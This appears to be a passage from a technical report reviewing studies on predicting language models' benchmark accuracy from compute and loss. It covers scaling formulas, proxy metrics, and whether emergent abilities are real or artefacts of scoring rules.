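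Bhagia and colleagues found that researchers can identify benchmarks that are likely to be hard to predict before the large run, using how much task loss varied across a small model's last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the sigmoid's error on the smaller target. Accuracy can be even noisier than task loss, partly because of how benchmarks score answers.

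As an intermediate step, task loss gave the best forecasts for MMLU, but the general loss on C4 worked better for the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA. The researchers suggest that C4 may contain text on similar subjects to those three benchmarks. They still recommend task loss for new benchmarks, which may not have this overlap with C4.

Their forecasts also covered only the full-answer format, not the lettered one. With lettered options, models score no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so forecasters can extrapolate little from small models. But the researchers say the lettered format reflects larger models' capabilities more accurately. An accurate forecast for one format of MMLU can therefore leave the score in another format unknown.

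### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had much better results with a different formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, as with the MMLU scores earlier, so that chance counts as zero and a perfect score as one:

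Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The researchers chose the logarithm because their measured curves rose slowly, then faster, then slowly again, whereas a power law for accuracy itself would flatten throughout. They left out any equivalent of irreducible loss because they assumed that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question correctly.

The Apple study used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, every model had 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the formula to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of held-out models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They ignored small models that scored less than five points above chance because these scores were too noisy.

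Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with six constants did slightly worse, with an average miss of 2.5 points. According to the paper's final fits, accuracy rises by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge and 23 on GSM8K between 6 × 10²¹ operations and the largest run. Relative to these gains, the forecast was excellent for ARC-Challenge, with an average miss of 0.7 points, but only fair for GSM8K, with an average miss of 5.6.

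The same researchers compared their formula with two kinds of two-stage forecast, one using a straight line from loss to accuracy and the other a sigmoid. Their direct forecast missed by an average of 1.5 points, the straight line by 4.4 and the sigmoid by 4.7. These averages seem to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The paper's separate results for those five give exactly the direct forecast's average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about forecasts for mathematics or programming.

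Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's larger prediction errors to compounding, in which the second curve amplifies errors from the first. This happened on ARC-Challenge in the ladder study. But in the Apple comparison, the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller training runs less closely on average than the direct formula did, so part of their disadvantage may come from the particular curves used rather than from having two stages.

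The Apple result does not overturn that of Bhagia and colleagues either. The ladder forecasts extrapolated 80 to 200 times beyond the largest small model and covered models trained on several hundred tokens per parameter. The Apple forecasts extrapolated at most 6.7 times, and the comparison used a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to other ratios by giving parameters and tokens separate terms, with an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. The direct forecast looks like the better choice over short distances with one training recipe, but none of these studies tested it over the distances that the ladder covered.

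The Apple data also give some support to the idea that pretraining loss predicts accuracy. Across these models, loss on C4 or other general text tracked benchmark accuracy about as closely as the probability the models gave to the benchmark's own answers. But the models all had the same design and similar training, so almost any measure of quality would have improved alongside the others.

### Points gained per doubling

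The direct formula gives an explicit answer to how much a doubling of compute adds to a score. Doubling C multiplies −ln Q by 2^−α, so the new score is

Q after one doubling = Q^(2^−α)

With an illustrative α of 0.15, the exponent is 0.901, and each doubling removes 9.9% of −ln Q. This is almost the same as the share of the reducible loss that a doubling removes under the Chinchilla law. But a constant percentage change in −ln Q does not mean a constant gain in points. To find where the gain is largest, write u for −ln Q, so that Q = e^−u. The rate at which Q rises with the logarithm of compute is then

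α × u × e^−u

This product is small when u is large, because the model gets almost nothing right, and when u is close to zero, because few errors are left. It peaks at u = 1, where Q is 1/e, or about 37%. The peak is at the same score for every benchmark that follows the formula, whatever its A and α.

At an α of 0.15, one doubling of compute raises a score of 5% by 1.7 points, a score of 50% by 3.5 points and a score of 90% by 0.9 points. The model starting at 5% gets a third more questions right, while the model starting at 90% makes about a tenth fewer errors. Going from 5% to 90% would take 32 doublings, or about five billion times the compute.

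Ten of the paper's 12 fitted values of α are above 0.15. They range from 0.13 for WebQS, a test of short factual answers, to 0.37 for GSM8K, with a median of about 0.19. These values assume that, in the paper's table of coefficients, the column headed "A" contains e^−α and the one headed "alpha" contains ln A. The headings appear to be wrong, because the numbers as labelled would imply perfect scores at every budget in the study, while the corrected reading matches the reported accuracies.

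The table shows how many points one doubling of compute adds at four starting scores. These gains were calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Benchmark | α | From 5% | From 37% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQS | 0.13 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Illustrative value | 0.15 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 2.2 |

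Doubling compute adds nearly three times as many points on GSM8K as on WebQS from the same starting score. Going from 5% to 90% would take 13 doublings on GSM8K and 37 on WebQS. The same improvement in a model can therefore look fast on one benchmark and slow on another, even when both follow smooth curves.

These are points on the rescaled score. On a four-option test, a Q of 37% corresponds to an ordinary accuracy of about 53%, and every gain is a quarter smaller when measured in points of accuracy. With an α of 0.15, the largest gain on such a test is 2.9 points of accuracy per doubling.

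The training data affect the exponents too. In the main experiments, a tenth of the text came from a set of worked mathematics problems, and 15% was code. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on the mathematics and programming benchmarks stayed at chance, although eight other benchmarks still followed the formula. A developer who changed the mixture between the small models and the large one therefore could not safely reuse the exponent of 0.37 for GSM8K.

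The formula probably overstates gains near the top of the scale for some benchmarks, because wrong or ambiguous questions make a perfect score impossible. In an appendix, the researchers added a constant to the formula to represent the highest achievable score. For PIQA, the fitted ceiling was 90% of the rescaled range, and the average error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. With that ceiling, the curve is steepest at 33% instead of 37%, and the gain from each doubling of compute falls toward zero as the score approaches 90%. Small models don't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling, though. For WebQS, the fitted ceiling was 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be correct.

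### Richer signals than average loss

Two methods published in 2026 are intended to improve the forecasts by measuring how well a model predicts individual tokens, which an average loss doesn't show.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network called NeuNeu to forecast a language model's benchmark accuracies. Its inputs are the probability that the language model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text, the language model's accuracies so far, and the amount of further training. It produces a range of likely future accuracies. They trained it on 144 public training runs covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training data, with results on 66 tasks.

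In tests on other runs, NeuNeu was given the accuracies from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for sigmoid curves that map average loss to accuracy. The researchers gave the sigmoids the true future loss, so all of the sigmoids' error came from converting loss to accuracy. The sigmoids did worst on unfamiliar model families, where their error was about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models with a new random seed.

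Most of NeuNeu's advantage over the sigmoids seems to come from using a flexible predictor that can see a benchmark's past accuracies, with token-level losses adding a smaller gain. On the ten benchmarks for which the paper gives separate results, the sigmoids missed by an average of 3.6 points, a version of NeuNeu that saw only past accuracies by 2.1, and the full NeuNeu by 1.8. A version that used average probabilities instead of token-level losses missed by 2.8 points, more than the version with no loss information, which supports the view that averaging discards something useful.

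NeuNeu estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, whereas a single fitted curve gives only one number. Its 80% prediction interval contained 77.6% of the true accuracies. Hu and colleagues also used NeuNeu to predict which of two training setups would end with the higher score. Its predictions were correct 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the sigmoids.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicted each token of worked solutions that people or stronger models had written for benchmark questions. A weak model may fail to solve a problem but still assign a fairly high probability to the right next step when given the earlier steps. Its predictions can therefore improve measurably while its benchmark score is still at chance.

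The researchers calculated 80 proxy metrics from these predictions. Each combines a measure, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most probable tokens, with a rule for weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. For each benchmark, they selected the metric that had been easiest to extrapolate early in training.

They tested the method on ten benchmarks with checkpoints from one model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The average errors were as follows:

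- 2.4 points for curves based on the proxy metrics
- 5.9 points for curves based on loss on general web text
- 5.5 points for curves based on compute

The proxies roughly halved the error. They were the most accurate predictors on five benchmarks, while general loss was best on three and compute on two. The accuracy of general loss varied widely, with an error of 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and 13.1 on ARC-Challenge. Loss and compute predicted about equally well in this test, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found a clear advantage for direct forecasts.

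The proxies had a larger advantage in ranking different models. Across 18 reasoning models from six families, a combination of proxy metrics had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on difficult held-out benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for general loss. The ranking method had learned from other benchmark results, which general loss did not use, but the gap is still large. Patel and colleagues showed that the proxy metrics could be extrapolated on those difficult benchmarks to about four times the compute, but they did not test forecasts of accuracy there.

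Both 2026 methods need early checkpoints from a training run to forecast the model's future accuracy. They can help a developer decide whether to continue the run. A developer deciding whether to pay for a model with ten times the compute has no such checkpoints and still has to extrapolate from smaller models.

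## How scoring rules turn smooth loss into sudden jumps

Forecasts of benchmark scores work best where small models already do better than chance. On some tasks, all the small models score at chance and only the largest do better, so a forecaster has no trend to extend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities that appear this way emergent and collected dozens of examples. The jumps are sudden partly because some scoring rules give no credit unless an answer is completely right, so a model's loss on the correct answers can fall for a long time before its score rises.

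GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. Models from three families did no better than chance on MMLU when trained with around 10²² operations, but much better with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

Researchers can also misjudge the cause of a flat stretch. GPT-3 and Chinchilla never beat chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested. It was trained with about five times Chinchilla's compute.

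Wei and colleagues also found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored near chance even though their loss on the correct answers fell as they grew. They suspected that strict scoring was hiding gradual progress on long answers, but considered this an incomplete explanation because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks.

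### Answers that must match exactly

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a formula and tested it. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. Suppose the answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of a correct answer = p^k

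The table shows what this means for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token, in nats | Expected wrong tokens | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% |

Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24, even though each step removes one wrong token from the average answer.

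If ℓ is the loss per token, p equals e^−ℓ, and the formula becomes

probability of a correct answer = e^(−kℓ)

Accuracy therefore depends on the total loss over the answer, kℓ. Halving that loss replaces the accuracy with its square root. Starting from 0.01%, successive halvings give 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. On a 100-question test, the first gain would be about one more correct answer, which would be easy to miss, and the later gains would look like a sudden jump.

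If the loss on the answer falls as a power of compute, this is the same curve as the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues. A longer answer then moves the rise in accuracy to higher compute without making it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. With their exponent for GSM8K, 0.37, a ten-token answer would need about 500 times as much compute as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. With long answers, it is therefore more likely that every model in a study falls on the flat part of the curve before the rise.

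A fast rise also requires the loss on the task to fall quickly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, on which GPT-3 models scored 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. For this report, we treated each score as a probability of success and used the exact-match formula to convert the scores to total losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats per answer. A power law drawn through the two smaller models predicts a score of 72% for the largest, fairly close to the actual 80%. But the prediction depends heavily on the rounded 1%. If the unrounded score were 0.5%, the prediction would be 81%, and if it were 1.5%, the prediction would be 63%.

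The jump is therefore compatible with a smooth but steep curve. Between the two smaller models, the loss on the answer fell by about 42% for each doubling of size, and compute grew in proportion to size in this family. On general text, a doubling of compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. At that rate, raising accuracy from 8% to 80% would take about 23 doublings, but GPT-3 did it in fewer than four. Exact-match scoring explains why the early progress was invisible, but not why the loss on addition fell so much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

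Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. Errors tend to cluster in hard questions, which makes the rise in accuracy more gradual. Suppose a test has two questions with ten-token answers and an average loss of 0.223 nats per token. If both are equally hard, the expected accuracy is 11%. If one has a loss of 0.05 and the other 0.396, the model gets the easy one right 61% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, for an average of 31%.

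Errors also cluster within answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 9% of tokens in natural text counted as key tokens. Loss on those tokens correlated at −0.96 with task performance, while loss on the rest had almost no correlation. If only a few tokens in an answer are uncertain, the effective k is much smaller than the answer's length.

### Changing the metric

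To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two arithmetic tasks to four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would need to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This measure improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly as p^k predicts as the answers got longer.

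The wide gap between model sizes added to the effect. The largest model tested was 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual rise between them would have looked like a single step.

For BIG-Bench, the researchers mostly had to rely on published scores. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, but that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. A comparison using LaMDA is more convincing because it kept the tasks and models the same. LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

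The same team also created jumps on purpose. They trained image classifiers whose accuracy improved steadily with size, then gave credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row, which made the scores rise abruptly. This proves that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced all the published jumps. The paper acknowledges this, but Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

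Berti and colleagues object that edit distance ignores the size of a mistake. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that the charts of accuracy with extra test questions use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Their third objection is to the BIG-Bench analysis, which counted an ability as emergent only if a model family's total improvement was more than 100 times the median change from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

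The last two objections seem stronger than the first. Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed only a measure that tracks the error rate per token. The threshold of 100 matters more, because it could exclude jumps that most people would call sudden.

Wei and colleagues had already given partial credit on three tasks that require written answers, and the jumps remained under every metric they used. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, score the overlap between an answer and a reference text. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so jumps under these two metrics may still come from the scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, nevertheless concludes that metrics explain only some of the reported jumps, because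 others also appear in smooth measures.

A smoother metric can give developers less noisy benchmark results and more accurate forecasts. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced benchmarks' usual scores with bits per byte on the correct answers. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP, and scaling-law forecasts became more accurate on 73% of benchmarks. But these were forecasts of bits per byte, so a developer who wants to know how many programs will run still has to convert them into that number.

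### Why wrong options matter in multiple choice

The p^k formula does not apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank the correct option above the others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how evaluators get from a model's predictions to its accuracy:

1. They take the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that text out of everything it could have written.
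2. They convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. They divide that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. They mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

(Many evaluators also adjust for the length of each option, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.)

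The researchers followed individual questions from 12 benchmarks through these steps, using models from five open families. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between training compute and the result of each step. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step didn't change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, only about 40% of questions were above 0.75. Accuracy tracked compute even less closely. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

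The wrong options, which do not affect the result until the third step, can make a model's score fall even as its loss improves. In an invented example, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct option has half the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model doubles the correct option's probability to 0.04, which lowers its loss on the correct answer by 0.69 nats, but it also raises one wrong option from 0.01 to 0.06. The correct option's share falls to 36%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

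In the real data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased, probably because models learn to give plausible answers more probability before they learn to favour the correct one. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in three BIG-Bench tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed close together in smaller LaMDA models, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose.

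Schaeffer and colleagues explain why fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out over a large benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, it affects accuracy only if one of them is close to the correct option in probability. For example, if the correct option has 40%, the model answers correctly when the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them has all of the remaining 60%, even though the wrong options average 20% in both cases.

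The Brier score does not solve this problem, because it also depends on the shares. It removes the sudden switch from wrong to right at the fourth step, but it cannot recover the information about the correct answer's original probability that was lost at the third. Its curve can therefore be smooth and still hard to predict, which is consistent with the 2023 result for LaMDA.

A benchmark's average score rises gradually if its questions switch from wrong to right at very different amounts of compute, but jumps if many switch at about the same amount. Multiple-choice questions answered by letter may switch together, because they all require the model to connect a letter with the text of an option. A model that can't do this will score at chance, whatever it has learned about the subject.

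A better forecast would include the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options are correlated. But the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one, and they left the problem to future work.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

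On a test of 200 questions, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero, and a model ten times better probably will too. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that can tell such models apart. The model generates answers to a question until one or two of them pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimated success rate is 2 ÷ 4,000, or 0.05%.

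Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, which would appear as zero on ordinary tests, and these rates rose steadily with model size. On three tasks, the rates followed the curve that the exact-match formula predicts when loss falls as a power of model size. One of these tasks was Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task often cited as an example of emergence.

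Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest model's success rate. They made one set of forecasts from the average success rate on each task and another by fitting a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
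|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the forecast missed by 0.05% of the true value. The other three question-by-question forecasts missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and, on Emoji Movie, 19%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and none of its success rates reached 6%. The experiment is good evidence that progress can be regular even while scores are zero, but it did not test whether a forecaster could predict when a score will climb from near zero to 50%.

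On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from a few examples, success rates accelerated beyond the expected curve. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell. Hu and colleagues proved that this acceleration cannot come from multiplying the success rates of several steps that each follow the expected curve. The easy steps improve first, and then the hardest step limits the overall success rate, so growth slows. They suggest that a model may contain several internal methods for solving a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. This explanation fitted their data, but they call their test of it superficial.

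PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A fixed number of attempts per question also limits what evaluators can learn, and *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more questions does not remove this limit. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a question, its true success rate could be zero or one in 1,000, and these rates imply very different results after 10,000 attempts. Forecasts beyond the observed number of attempts therefore depend partly on assumptions about how success rates vary between questions.

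### When only a complete answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to the mirage argument, Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but denied that this makes them unimportant. He argued that exact match is often the right metric because it measures what the user wants. Someone who asks for 15 + 23, for example, wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add.

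Wei added that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The ladder forecasts of Bhagia and colleagues have since provided some evidence, but they left out questions answered by choosing a letter, on which small models score at chance. Wei's point therefore still applies to the tasks that prompted the debate, on which small models show no visible success.

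*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares these sudden jumps to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete can jump about that high. Many reasoning tasks likewise require a model to get every step in a series right, so errors compound over long tasks. The post argues that people often cannot divide a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer could therefore forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

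How suddenly a model becomes useful also depends on whether the user can check its answers. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can ask for 100 attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will pass 63% of the time, so the model is useful even though its single-attempt score is only 1%. A user who can't check the answers may have little use for a model that is right 60% of the time, and may need accuracy close to 100%.

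## Abilities that appear only below a certain loss

Strict scoring can make steady progress look like a jump, but some jumps remain with smoother measures. The best-documented case is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared models at equal loss instead of equal size or compute. Models did no better than chance on four benchmarks until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to improve.

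### Comparing models at equal loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same kind of architecture, the same tokenizer and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all three. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curves. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

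On eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the factual quiz TriviaQA, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run can be misleading because the learning rate has not yet come down. The researchers therefore trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. These models had similar curves on the eight steadily improving benchmarks and stayed close to chance on the other four. The largest of these runs used about 9 × 10²¹ operations by the 6ND rule. Near-chance performance at that scale agrees with the earlier finding that three other model families were still at chance on MMLU at around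 10²² operations.

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the threshold, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls smoothly with model size, so a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. This would explain why earlier researchers thought that some abilities belonged only to large models. The figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other model families, since it depends on the text and the tokenizer. The paper also warns that larger models may not bring any new thresholds.

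### Checking the threshold with smoother measures

To test whether there was earlier progress that accuracy didn't measure, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This also started to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score, the squared-error measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement means little. On a four-option test, a model can improve its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, by switching from always answering A with full confidence to always giving each option 25%. The models' scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

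This is good evidence of a real threshold on multiple-choice exams but weaker evidence of one in mathematics, because the smoother measures covered only MMLU and C-Eval. Exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch in GSM8K scores.

The examination result might also reflect the format of the questions, since a model can know a subject before it learns to answer by letter. However, RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning, which suggests that format is not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU has a threshold because it is harder, though they did not test this separately.

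A later study, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), uses no lettered options and instead compares the log-probabilities that a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. For most types of grammatical rule, the gap between the two widened over the same part of training in which accuracy rose. The model improved on different rules at different checkpoints while the training loss fell smoothly, so the loss alone did not indicate which rule the model was about to learn.

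### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling studies use one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, and found that on some tasks the runs split into one group that succeeded and another that failed. As models grow, the share of successful runs can rise gradually even though each run seems either to succeed or to fail outright.

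In the invented example below, a run that learns the task scores 80% and a run that does not scores 5%.

| Parameters | Runs that learn the task | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2 billion | 30% | 27.5% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 billion | 90% | 72.5% | 80% |

Some models with 1 billion parameters can learn the task, but a researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump from 5% to 80% and might conclude that it requires 4 billion.

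Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit problems. They trained 200 models of each size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers. At three layers, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, well before most runs succeeded. Successful and unsuccessful runs still formed distinct groups when scored by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, instead of exact-match accuracy.

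Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each version on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, which is the score for guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better. The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, but the pretraining loss did not, so it could not be used to tell which runs had succeeded. Since the successful group's scores start at the level of guessing, this experiment mainly tests whether a model has learned the answer format, not the subjects.

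*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more natural evidence from Pythia, a family of openly published models, using ten complete training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned it, some of the smaller ones never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

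The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier model gained most of the missing performance, so the jump had an identifiable cause inside the network. But the tasks were very simple and the models very small, and nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to see how much its abilities vary by chance between runs.

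If an ability appears only below a certain loss, a forecast needs both the probability that a run will acquire it and the score the run will get if it does. A curve fitted to single runs doesn't separate the two.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning can help forecast when models will begin to beat chance on a task, even when every existing model performs at chance without it. Models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised that loss further. The researchers could measure how this loss changed as they reduced the data, then extrapolate to a model with no fine-tuning.

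They described accuracy with a line that is flat and then rises:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score at chance, A is the slope, L is the pretraining loss and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

After fitting the constants, they set D to the number of examples in the ordinary prompt, which gives the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

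Snell and colleagues tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, an open model series. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones on all four benchmarks. To see how early a forecast could succeed, they then removed the later checkpoints and compared the compute of the strongest model left in the fit with that of the first model past the threshold.

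| Benchmark | How far ahead, in compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 0.9 |

These distances are short, and a forecast counted as correct if it came within a generous 0.1 nats of the true threshold. Under the published Chinchilla coefficients, raising compute 4.3 times from 10²² operations, roughly the starting point for MMLU, lowers the loss by about 0.09 nats. This report's calculation is rough because OpenLLaMA used different training data, but it suggests that the permitted error was about as large as the distance forecast. The errors in the main test were well below the limit, but on GSM8K one of the early forecasts failed even though a forecast from weaker models had succeeded.

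The researchers also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model to check this.

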